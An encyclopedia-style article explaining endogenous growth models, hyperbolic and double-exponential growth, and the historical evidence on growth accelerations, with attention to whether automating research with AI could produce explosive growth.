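# Endogenous growth models of sudden growth acceleration and their application to transformative technology

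## Growth rates, ideas and the arithmetic of acceleration

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output over time, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP) per person. For most of history, GDP per person barely changed from one generation to the next. Since the early nineteenth century, it has risen steadily in the industrialised countries, by between one and two percent a year. Older growth models treat technology as coming from outside the economy. Endogenous growth models treat it as something people produce through research, schooling or practice, and so try to explain the growth rate itself. For some parameter values, the growth rate in these models keeps rising instead of settling at a constant level. Economists have therefore used them to explain the Industrial Revolution and to ask whether a technology that automated much of the work of invention, with artificial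 intelligence as the leading case, could cause another acceleration.

A growth rate is easiest to grasp as a doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. At 0.1 percent a year, income doubles in 700 years. At 2 percent, it doubles in 35 years, which the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes as about once in a working life. At 30 percent, a threshold some writers use for "explosive" growth, income doubles in a little over two and a half years (the rule of 70 is less accurate at high rates).

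### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose income per person grows at 2 percent a year, and then a new technology makes every worker 20 percent more productive. Firms take ten years to adopt it. During those ten years growth runs at 3.9 percent, nearly double the old rate. Then everyone has the technology, and growth drops back to 2 percent. Income stays 20 percent above its old path for good, but the gap never widens. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting change in the rate itself, and a small one looks unimpressive at first:

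| Path | Growth, years 1–10 | Growth afterwards | Lead over old path, year 10 | Year 37 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time 20% gain | 3.9% | 2.0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Lasting half-point rise | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 20% | 63% |

Anyone who looked only at the first decade would pick the wrong row as the acceleration. A single event can have both a level effect and a growth effect. Aghion and Howitt's textbook chapter *Product Variety* (2008) gives the example of trade. Access to foreign components immediately raises producers' productivity, which is a level effect, and it may also make the next innovation cheaper, which would be a growth effect.

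### Why capital alone runs out

In 1956 Robert Solow and Trevor Swan each published the growth model that most later work starts from. Output comes from capital (machines, buildings) and labour. Doubling both doubles output, but adding capital alone raises output by less and less, because the same workers have to run more machines. Gancia and Zilibotti (2005) explain in *Horizontal Innovation in the Theory of Growth and Development* that if some inputs are in fixed supply and the return to each input falls towards zero, growth cannot last unless technology improves for some reason outside the model.

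For example, suppose output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker, people save and invest 24 percent of output, and 6 percent of capital wears out each year. An economy with one unit of capital per worker produces one unit of output and invests 0.24, while 0.06 wears out, so its capital grows by 18 percent a year and its output by about 6 percent. At four units of capital, output growth has slowed to 1.2 percent. At eight units, output is 2, investment and wear are both 0.48, and growth stops. If people then double their saving rate, output rises to 2.83 and stops growing again, so saving more raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

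Growth resumes if technology, written A, makes each worker more effective by, say, 2 percent a year. Capital per worker and output per worker then also grow at 2 percent, and the economy is on a balanced growth path, where every variable grows at a constant rate. This matches the modern record fairly well. But all lasting growth in the model comes from A, and the model does not explain what determines A.

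### Where technology comes from

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) starts from the observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that two factories can use the same design at once, though not the same machine. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To make twice as many, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Doubling every input, including ideas, therefore more than doubles output. If the firm had also doubled the engineering hours, it might have had a 30-megabyte drive, and its total output of storage would have tripled.

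This creates a problem about payment. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, revenue would cover wages and the interest on the factory and leave nothing for the engineers. So private research needs some monopoly profit, which a patent can supply. The patent protects only part of the idea's value, though. A rival may not build the patented widget but may read the patent and learn from it, and in Romer's model every researcher draws on the entire stock of past designs. With R for the skilled labour in research and δ for a constant, new designs arrive at the rate

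dA/dt = δ R A

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δR, so a constant research effort sustains constant growth forever, which economists call fully endogenous growth. Romer acknowledged that this follows from making the right-hand side exactly proportional to A, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose that form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

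New designs never make old ones obsolete in Romer's model, but they do in Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of what Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction". A firm with the best version of a product earns monopoly profits until another firm improves on it and takes the market. If each improvement is 10 percent better than the last and one arrives every five years on average, productivity grows by about 1.9 percent a year. If research effort doubles and improvements come twice as often, growth doubles too, but each innovator now expects two and a half years of profit instead of five, which weakens the incentive to do research. The growth rate settles where these two effects balance, but that rate may not be best for society. Innovators ignore the help their work gives to later inventors, which is a reason to subsidise research, but they also ignore the profits they take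 from the previous leader, which is a reason not to.

There is some evidence that displacement matters. *Product Variety* reports work by Broda, Greenfield and Weinstein on trade among 73 countries from 1994 to 2003, which found that new imported varieties contributed only about 0.1 of the roughly 2 percentage points of annual productivity growth in the median developed country. It also reports that productivity in British plants grew faster when obsolete suppliers closed, the opposite of what one would expect if variety alone drove growth. Aghion and Howitt are not neutral judges between their model and Romer's, and they acknowledge that import data miss varieties invented at home.

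Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 economics Nobel for this model, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr received the other half. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) describes the puzzle behind both halves, which is why innovation, though ancient, has sustained growth only for the past two centuries. Mokyr's answer also involves feedback. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen knew that a technique worked but seldom why, and natural philosophers worked without much reference to the crafts. Once people began using each kind of knowledge to correct the other, as when engineers drew on insights into atmospheric pressure and vacuums to improve the steam engine, one invention could lead to the next.

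### The ideas production function

Romer's equation has an awkward implication. If growth equals δR, then doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. The number of American researchers has risen a great deal since 1950, and growth has stayed at around 2 percent. Jones kept Romer's framework and loosened its exponents. The result is the ideas production function:

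growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people do research at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. Romer's model is the case λ = 1, β = 0. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) compares a β above 1 to a fishing pond in which each catch makes the next fish harder to find. With β between 0 and 1, the accumulated stock of ideas still helps a researcher find more new ideas per year than a predecessor did, but not enough to sustain the percentage growth rate.

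Steady growth now takes one line of algebra. Let research input grow at a constant rate n. Then R^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if these cancel, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) n = r n

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With λ = 1 and β = 2, r is one half, so technology grows at 2 percent a year when the research workforce grows at 4 percent. If the workforce stops growing, technological progress slows towards zero. These models are called semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but its long-run pace depends on something outside the model, usually population growth. William Nordhaus found the same implication in 1969 and called it a "peculiar result".

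If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 4 percent a year, the growth rate in Romer's model doubles at once and then rises in step with the number of researchers, staying at twice what it would otherwise have been. In Jones's model, with the numbers above, growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent and then falls to 3.0 percent after ten years, 2.5 after twenty-five and 2.1 after fifty. Technology ends up 41 percent above its old path. The extra researchers therefore have a level effect, raising the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, although growth takes about half a century to return close to its old rate. Jones (1998) states in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?* that, in models built on ideas, a larger population raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. Economists still dispute which, and estimates of r differ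 widely between fields.

### Slowing, steady and runaway growth

So far research input has grown for reasons of its own. Acceleration becomes possible when better technology itself brings more research, whether because a more productive economy feeds more people or because machines do some of the inventing. The simplest way to study such a feedback is to fold all of it into one exponent, p:

dA/dt = k A^p

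The growth rate is then k A^(p−1), and the sign of p − 1 decides everything. Below 1, growth slows as A rises. At exactly 1 it is constant, and A follows an ordinary exponential. Above 1, each advance speeds up the next. Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p) k t

where A₀ is the starting level. When p is above 1 the right-hand side shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at a finite date, at which A is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is a finite-time singularity. If g₀ is today's growth rate, the date lies 1/((p − 1) g₀) years ahead. For p = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years.

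Infinitely many doublings fit into a century because each takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The first takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, and the infinite series adds up to 100 years.

A narrower case falls between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws attention to equations such as dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is a double exponential. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, yet A stays finite at every date. Each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies it by a fixed factor. Successive doublings still take less time, but the times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give an economic example in which machines can do all the work of making more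 machines while technology improves at a constant rate.

All four paths below start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2 percent, and in the two accelerating cases the growth rate initially rises at the same speed.

| Path | Year 50: level (growth) | Year 90: level (growth) | Year 99: level (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.3 (1.3%) | 3.6 (1.1%) | 4.0 (1.0%) |
| p = 1, exponential | 2.7 (2%) | 6.0 (2%) | 7.2 (2%) |
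| Double-exponential | 3.7 (3.3%) | 18.5 (4.9%) | 29 (5.4%) |
| p = 1.5, hyperbolic | 4.0 (4%) | 100 (20%) | 10,000 (200%) |

After fifty years the two accelerating paths are still close and would be hard to distinguish in noisy data, but forty years later they are far apart.

Ord notes that researchers who use these equations generally expect them to stop matching reality somewhere before the singularity, but a hyperbola can still be the best simple description of a long period before that. Ord's stronger objection is that improvements feed back instantly in these equations, whereas a real feedback loop takes time because someone has to design a new chip, make it and put it to work. If each round takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and no singularity can occur however large p is. For example, a rule with p = 2 gives hyperbolic growth in continuous time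 but only double-exponential growth in steps of fixed length. Growth can still be very fast, but a forecast date for the singularity is no longer meaningful.

### When one input holds back another

Whether more machines can make up for a shortage of workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much firms change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. If σ = 2, a 1 percent rise in the wage relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 2 percent more machines per worker.

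Suppose an economy with one unit of machines and one of labour produces one unit of output, and the two inputs matter equally at the start. If machines increase tenfold while labour stays fixed, the effect on output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is one half, output rises to 1.8. A further tenfold increase in machines raises it only to 1.98, and no quantity of machines can raise it past 2, because labour has become the bottleneck. If σ is 1, the same two steps raise output to 3.2 and then 10. If σ is 2, they raise it to 4.3 and then 30.

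Solow's result depends on whether σ is above 1. Growth from capital accumulation ran out in the example above because the return to an extra machine fell towards zero. With σ = 2, an extra machine in this example adds at least a quarter of a unit of output, however many there are already. If people save enough to outpace wear, capital can then sustain growth without improvements in technology. Trammell and Korinek take the evidence to show that σ between capital and labour is 1 or below today, and much of what they expect from advanced AI comes from the possibility that it would raise σ above 1.

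### What a feedback loop has to return

Suppose that each doubling of technology leads to m doublings of research input. By the definition of r, those lead to m × r further doublings of technology. If mr is greater than 1, each round is bigger than the last, and growth accelerates even if nothing outside this feedback loop is growing. The exponent p in the earlier equation is 1 + λm − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when mr does. In the simplest case, research input rises in proportion to technology, so m is 1 and the condition is r > 1.

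A feedback loop with mr below 1 can still raise long-run growth. If research input also grows at a rate n for reasons outside the loop, growth settles at rn/(1 − mr). With r at one half and n at 4 percent, introducing a loop with m = 1 raises steady growth from 2 percent to 4 percent. This increase is large and permanent, but the growth rate stops rising once the economy has adjusted. At mr = 1, growth is exponential if n is zero and double-exponential if n is positive.

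Both m and r can change over time. If research needs both computers and laboratory work, with σ at one half, the first tenfold increase in computers adds 82 percent to effective research input and the next adds 9 percent, so m falls towards zero as computers increase relative to laboratory work. Ideas may also get harder to find as a field matures, which would lower r. A feedback loop can therefore start above the threshold, accelerate for some time, and fall below it long before the equation would have reached infinity.

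## The historical record of jumps in growth

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. On these figures, the world economy grew by about 0.05 percent a year until 1820, doubling about every 1,300 years, and by 2.3 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 30 years. Growth is clearly far faster now than before the Industrial Revolution, but how it sped up is much less certain because most of the early numbers are guesses.

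Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of output before then depend mostly on estimates of population. The figure for 10,000 BC, for instance, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a year's bare subsistence. Rome and China took censuses, but for most other places scholars have much less evidence. Much of this research uses population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

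Evidence from before farming is thinner still. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) starts from genetic evidence for a population of about ten thousand two million years ago. To reach 4 million by 10,000 BC, that population had to double fewer than nine times, or about once every 230,000 years. After farming spread, it doubled around every 900 years. That acceleration would be larger than the one that came with industry, but only a handful of population estimates support it.

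### England from 1250 to 1870

England has some of the best long records of wages and population, and Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) use them in *When Did Growth Begin?* to work out when productivity started to rise. Their method relies on the supply of land being fixed, so that as population grows, each worker produces less and wages fall. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and real wages rose substantially. By 1630, population and wages had both returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. This implies that productivity had barely changed, since higher productivity would have raised wages for the same number of workers.

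In its simplest form the calculation is

log W = constant + log A − α log L

where W is the real wage, A productivity and L the number of workers. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, on either side of the Black Death, gives an α of 0.70, so a 1 percent fall in the workforce raises wages by about 0.7 percent. Any wage change that population cannot account for is then a change in productivity.

On this evidence, productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent per decade, or half a percent a year, from 1810 to 1860. The starting date is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60 percent, and before 1680 it is 73 percent, though richer versions also favour 1600. The method cannot distinguish zero growth from very slow growth. World population estimates used by the economist Michael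 Kremer, who modelled population and invention as a feedback loop, imply productivity growth of 0.4 percent per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is within the margin of error.

The size of the nineteenth-century jump depends heavily on how the model treats land:

| Version of the model | Growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | Growth per decade, after about 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
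| Adding capital and a population response | 3% | 16% |
| Also letting land matter less after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

Coal-fired steam engines made it possible to produce energy without fields and forests. Bouscasse and colleagues count this as a change in the structure of the economy but acknowledge that a less detailed model would count it as productivity growth. A theory of the Industrial Revolution therefore has to explain either a very large rise in productivity growth or a modest rise together with the end of dependence on land. In every version, two centuries of slow growth separate stagnation from the nineteenth-century acceleration.

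Other researchers read the English record differently. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in output per person from 1270 onwards. In Gregory Clark's series, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the gap to an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series, which Clark later corrected. The error produced a spurious fall of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. The rest of the gap comes from differences in data and method.

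### Steady growth at the frontier

The most productive countries, which economists call the frontier, cannot grow by copying others, so their growth has to come mainly from new technology. The United States has been at or near the frontier for most of its history. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), its income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Over the same two centuries, its population growth fell from 2.9 to 0.7 percent a year. Whatever caused the earlier acceleration did not keep raising the growth rate of American incomes.

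Some economists doubt that growth at the frontier is exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, which is p = 0 in the notation of the previous section. If productivity starts at 1 and gains 0.02 a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent fifty years later, when it has doubled. The yearly gain does change over longer periods. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, dates increases in it to around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which would make the frontier record a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last. These results concern productivity, though, and income per person also depends on capital, schooling and hours worked.

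### Catch-up accelerations

South Korea's income per person was growing by 0.6 percent a year before 1962 and then grew by 6.9 percent a year for eight years. Such accelerations are fairly common. Poorer countries can grow this fast because they can adopt technology that already exists, but their growth slows as they approach the technological frontier, as Japan's did.

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, define a growth acceleration by three conditions. Income per person must grow by at least 3.5 percent a year over eight years, this rate must be at least 2 percentage points higher than before, and income must end above its previous peak, which excludes countries that are only recovering from a slump. They found 83 accelerations starting between 1957 and 1992, in 60 of the 110 countries they studied. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting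 one in any given decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, which left income almost 40 percent higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been.

Many of these episodes did not last. Of the 69 with enough later data, 37 were followed by a decade of growth at 2 percent a year or more. In 16 cases growth continued more slowly, and in the other 16 income fell.

Growth accelerations were also very hard to predict. Hausmann and colleagues tested export and import prices, changes of political regime, and economic liberalisation as predictors. Even though their statistical model was fitted to data that included the outcomes, it gave countries that did take off an average predicted probability of acceleration of only 10.1 percent, against 6.6 percent for the whole sample. Fewer than one in five liberalisations led to an acceleration, and more than 85 percent of accelerations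 happened without liberalisation. Reform did make a lasting acceleration more likely, while a windfall from export prices tended to produce growth that soon faded.

The number of episodes depends on the definition. Measuring growth over five years instead of eight gives 125 episodes, and measuring it over ten years gives only 37. One episode is the United States in 1961, though its long-run growth rate hardly changed. The data are a problem too, even for recent decades. World Bank figures cover 53 of the episodes and confirm 40 of them. For Haiti after 1990, one data set shows income per person growing by 12.7 percent a year and the other shows it shrinking by 5 percent.

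So the 83 episodes provide little evidence about how often growth accelerates at the frontier itself. There are only one or two clear cases of that, and researchers looking for more have had to use the ancient data.

### One curve or several eras

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They used the feedback equation of the previous section, with population in place of technology and the exponent p written as 1 + B. If B is zero, splitting a population into two isolated halves does not change how fast it grows. They argued that a larger population could grow faster because people copy each other's inventions, which makes B positive.

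A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that world population was still finite, and the date has since passed. The forecast had begun to fail long before, as population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Growth in world output slowed less, and later work on hyperbolic growth mostly uses output instead of population.

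Hanson proposed instead that history consists of a few eras, each with its own constant growth rate. A new way of growing starts out too small to notice, and total growth speeds up once the new way outweighs the old one. Hanson fitted two versions of this model to 54 estimates of world output. One adds four exponentials together. The other, which Hanson prefers, combines three and lets each transition be sharp or gradual.

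| Era | Doubling time, four exponentials added | Doubling time, three combined |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions miss the data by less than 2 percent on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the advantage of the eras, since each version has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three. The doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is also odd, because it means growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never approached. In Hanson's preferred version, the transition to industry is still under way, and industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020.

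Roodman returned to the single curve and added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes after it. When the model is fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the growth rate rises with output to the power B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so a tenfold larger economy grows about 3.5 times as fast. In one of twenty simulated histories, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, and in others it is still finite in AD 5000. Simulations that start from actual output in 2019 vary much less. Their median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

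Roodman hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it did not. The model also does not match the past two centuries well. Roodman tested it by fitting it only to data before a given year and comparing its range of predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, which suggests that industrialisation was more than an ordinary fluctuation around the curve. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than predicted. Leaving the shocks aside, the formula in the previous section implies that a singularity 28 years away with p = 1.55 requires growth of 6.5 percent a year in 2019. The world economy grew by 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

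### How much the ancient data can settle

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects that nobody knows enough about the ancient economy to choose between these shapes. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Taking such figures at face value up to 1700, Garfinkel estimates that the exponent B for population is between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which means exponential growth. He sees almost no evidence that the rise in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend.

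The researcher Paul Christiano replied with a calculation. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced a 13,000-fold increase between 10,000 BC and AD 1, from 4 million people to 52 billion, so growth must have accelerated at some point. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled in the following fifteen centuries, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, to 400 million people. That is not far above the usual estimates, so the evidence of acceleration disappears. Christiano accepted that errors of this size are plausible, so the case for a steady acceleration between farming and industry depends largely on an uncertain estimate of the population in AD 1.

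Because the data are so weak, the choice between the two shapes depends largely on which seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano favours the single curve because it has fewer parameters and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the figures improve. Garfinkel answers that the post-1500 record would look much the same if farming societies had changed into industrial ones over a few centuries. Mobile foragers could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscle, so each kind of economy could plausibly have had its own range of growth rates. Christiano thinks a long list of such differences weakens the argument, because its supporters then have to explain why they all changed together.

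Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mainly testing whether growth is *proportional* to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, but any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel's range excludes 1 but includes most values between 0 and 0.5, so Roodman is right that the estimate cannot rule out hyperbolic growth, though it cannot support it either. Roodman conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over.

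### What each shape implies about another jump

If the single curve is roughly right, growth speeds up because the economy gets larger, so another acceleration would need no special cause. The steady growth at the frontier over the past two centuries would need explaining instead. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but takes the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests. This instability could lead to a boom or, just as easily, to a collapse, for instance if growth destroyed a natural resource that production depends on.

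If history consists of separate eras, the growth rate stays roughly constant until something starts a new one. Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones and, in the preferred version, predicts an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, probably within a century. In a later abstract, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. The evidence is weak because the forecast uses three past ratios, one of which compares the growth of the human population with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years. When Hanson simply adds the exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Roodman notes that a continuing series of such eras would also end in a singularity, because an economy that doubles in days would soon be large enough for the next transition.

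Garfinkel thinks industrialisation is at least as likely to have been a one-off change as part of a longer trend. If it was a one-off, there is no past trend to extrapolate, and a new jump would need its own cause.

One can draw a weaker conclusion without choosing a shape for the growth curve. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* sets out an "ignorance perspective", on which growth has risen greatly over history for reasons that economists do not fully understand, so another rise deserves some probability. Christiano similarly holds that the long record supports only a "maybe, maybe not" about another acceleration, which is still a large change for anyone who had assumed that the future would resemble the last hundred years.

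## Population growth and invention reinforcing each other

If growth did follow a single accelerating curve for most of history, something must have made larger economies grow faster. The usual explanation is that a larger population contains more inventors, whose inventions let the same land feed more people. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee modeled this loop mathematically, combining Thomas Malthus's view that the food supply limits population with Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to.

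In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) dropped Boserup's half of the theory. That half implies that people should put less effort into invention as they get richer, whereas over most of history income and the pace of invention rose together. Kremer's version relies only on the nonrivalry of ideas. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use each invention.

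### The loop in two equations

The first equation describes farming on a fixed amount of land:

income per person = A L^(−α)

L is population and α is the share of output that goes to landowners, for which one third is a generous estimate. At one third, a 1 percent increase in population lowers income per person by about a third of a percent, unless technology improves. Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore returns to the same level, and population rises in proportion to A^(1/α), where A is the level of technology. If technology doubles, population eventually grows eightfold and income per person is unchanged.

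The second equation is the ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, and with the whole population as the research input:

growth rate of A = δ L

Since population grows 1/α times as fast as technology,

growth rate of L = (δ/α) L

The growth rate of population is proportional to population size. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer estimates that population growth rises by 0.524 percentage points for every extra billion people. The table compares the doubling times this estimate implies with those interpolated from Kremer's population figures.

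| World population | Doubling time, equation | Doubling time, data |
|---|---|---|
| 125 to 250 million | 760 years | 1,300 years |
| 250 to 500 million | 380 years | 630 years |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 190 years | 250 years |
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 years | 110 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 years | 43 years |

The equation fits poorly for the ancient world and closely for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but then it fails. The next doubling, from four to eight billion people, should have taken 24 years. It took 48, according to the United Nations, which dates the eighth billion to 2022.

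### When ideas get harder to find

A positive β weakens the loop without necessarily stopping it. With the full ideas production function, technology grows at δ L^λ A^(−β). While income stays at subsistence, A rises in proportion to L^α, so

growth rate of L is proportional to L^(λ − αβ)

Growth remains hyperbolic as long as λ > αβ, or equivalently r > α. This is the same as the condition mr > 1, because each doubling of technology brings 1/α doublings of population, which makes m equal to 1/α. When land's share α is a third, m is 3 and r only has to exceed one third. If λ = 1 and each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage (β = 1), the exponent falls from 1 to 2/3, but population still reaches infinity at a finite date. With λ = 1, β would have to be at least 3 to prevent that.

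Kremer's figures easily pass this test. Assuming technology now grows at 2 percent a year, population grows at 1 percent, and the historical exponent is 1, Kremer gets λ = 6/5 and β = 3/5, so r is 2. That is probably too high, because the number of researchers has grown faster than population, and more research effort for the same progress means a lower r. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for r in the modern economy, which would put the loop at the threshold. But returns to research in modern laboratories may be a poor guide to returns to tinkering among ancient farmers.

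### A million years of population growth

Kremer's first test compares the level of population with its subsequent growth in 37 periods since one million BC. Population level accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when longer periods get more weight. There should be no relationship if technology improved at a pace unrelated to the number of people. When Kremer estimates the exponent instead of assuming that it equals 1, he gets values between 0.9 and 1.4.

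On these figures, population growth was already accelerating before the industrial era. It was less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600.

Postwar growth is evidence against the alternative explanation that technology accelerated by itself, with each invention making the next one easier and population merely following. If population had no effect on invention (λ = 0), β would have to be about −3 to fit the same data, so a doubling of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any comparable rise in its growth rate.

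The weak population estimates are a more serious problem. Kremer replies that random errors would hide the relationship rather than create it. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so a small population appears alongside rapid growth. Kremer also finds the relationship in three other data sets, though one has only five observations.

This reply addresses random errors, but not the worry that most of the figures come from a few people's guesses. Later data sets provide little check because they reuse some of the same figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, and that Bradford DeLong's output series uses Kremer's own population figures. The early data show that growth was close to zero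 when the population was small, but they are too rough to show that growth was *proportional* to population.

### Landmasses cut off from one another

Kremer's second test depends less on ancient population figures. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If each part began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors. They should therefore have had better technology and denser populations by about 1500, when European voyages ended their isolation.

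| Landmass | Area, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | Iron tools, printing, ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles |
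| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | Inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after isolation |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by area exactly. This would happen by chance one time in 24 for the four inhabited landmasses, and one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. The population figure for the Americas is at the low end of estimates, but a higher estimate would not change the order.

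The model matches the ranking of the regions by population density better than it matches the densities themselves. To reproduce the density of the Old World, Kremer has to assume that population growth rises by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the estimate from the first test. Even then, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the figure in the table. Kremer suggests that differences in land quality or an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC may explain part of the gap.

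Five landmasses are also a very small sample, and area may matter for other reasons, such as a larger landmass having more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate. Tasmania is the most persuasive case because its people had once been connected to the Australian mainland. Archaeological evidence shows that they could once make bone tools, an ability they lost after the separation. The simple model cannot produce such a loss because technology in it never declines, but a version in which small populations forget techniques could.

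### China and the role of institutions

By Kremer's figures, China had about a quarter of the world's people in 1500, yet industrialisation began in England. Kremer answers that inventions spread, even if it takes centuries, so the population that matters is the world's. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because its institutions and skills let it use technology invented elsewhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the model cannot explain where an acceleration starts.

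Kremer shows that even if crowding makes people poorer and so less able to invent, an extra person reduces total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Over the long run, population grew because technology had improved, so income per person did not fall as population rose.

Kremer accepts that institutions explain much of the difference between countries and much of the change over shorter periods. Over many millennia their effects should average out, provided institutions are unrelated to population. But if institutions improved over time, some of the growth that the model attributes to population was due to institutions.

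### More people or better-paid inventors

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, tries to separate the two with a model in which the share of output paid to inventors can change over time and equals the share of the workforce looking for new ideas. Jones assumes a share of 5 percent for the twentieth century, sets λ to 3/4 and β to 1/2, and chooses earlier shares so that the simulated population matches Kremer's data. Jones attributes periods of stagnant or falling population to temporary losses of productivity.

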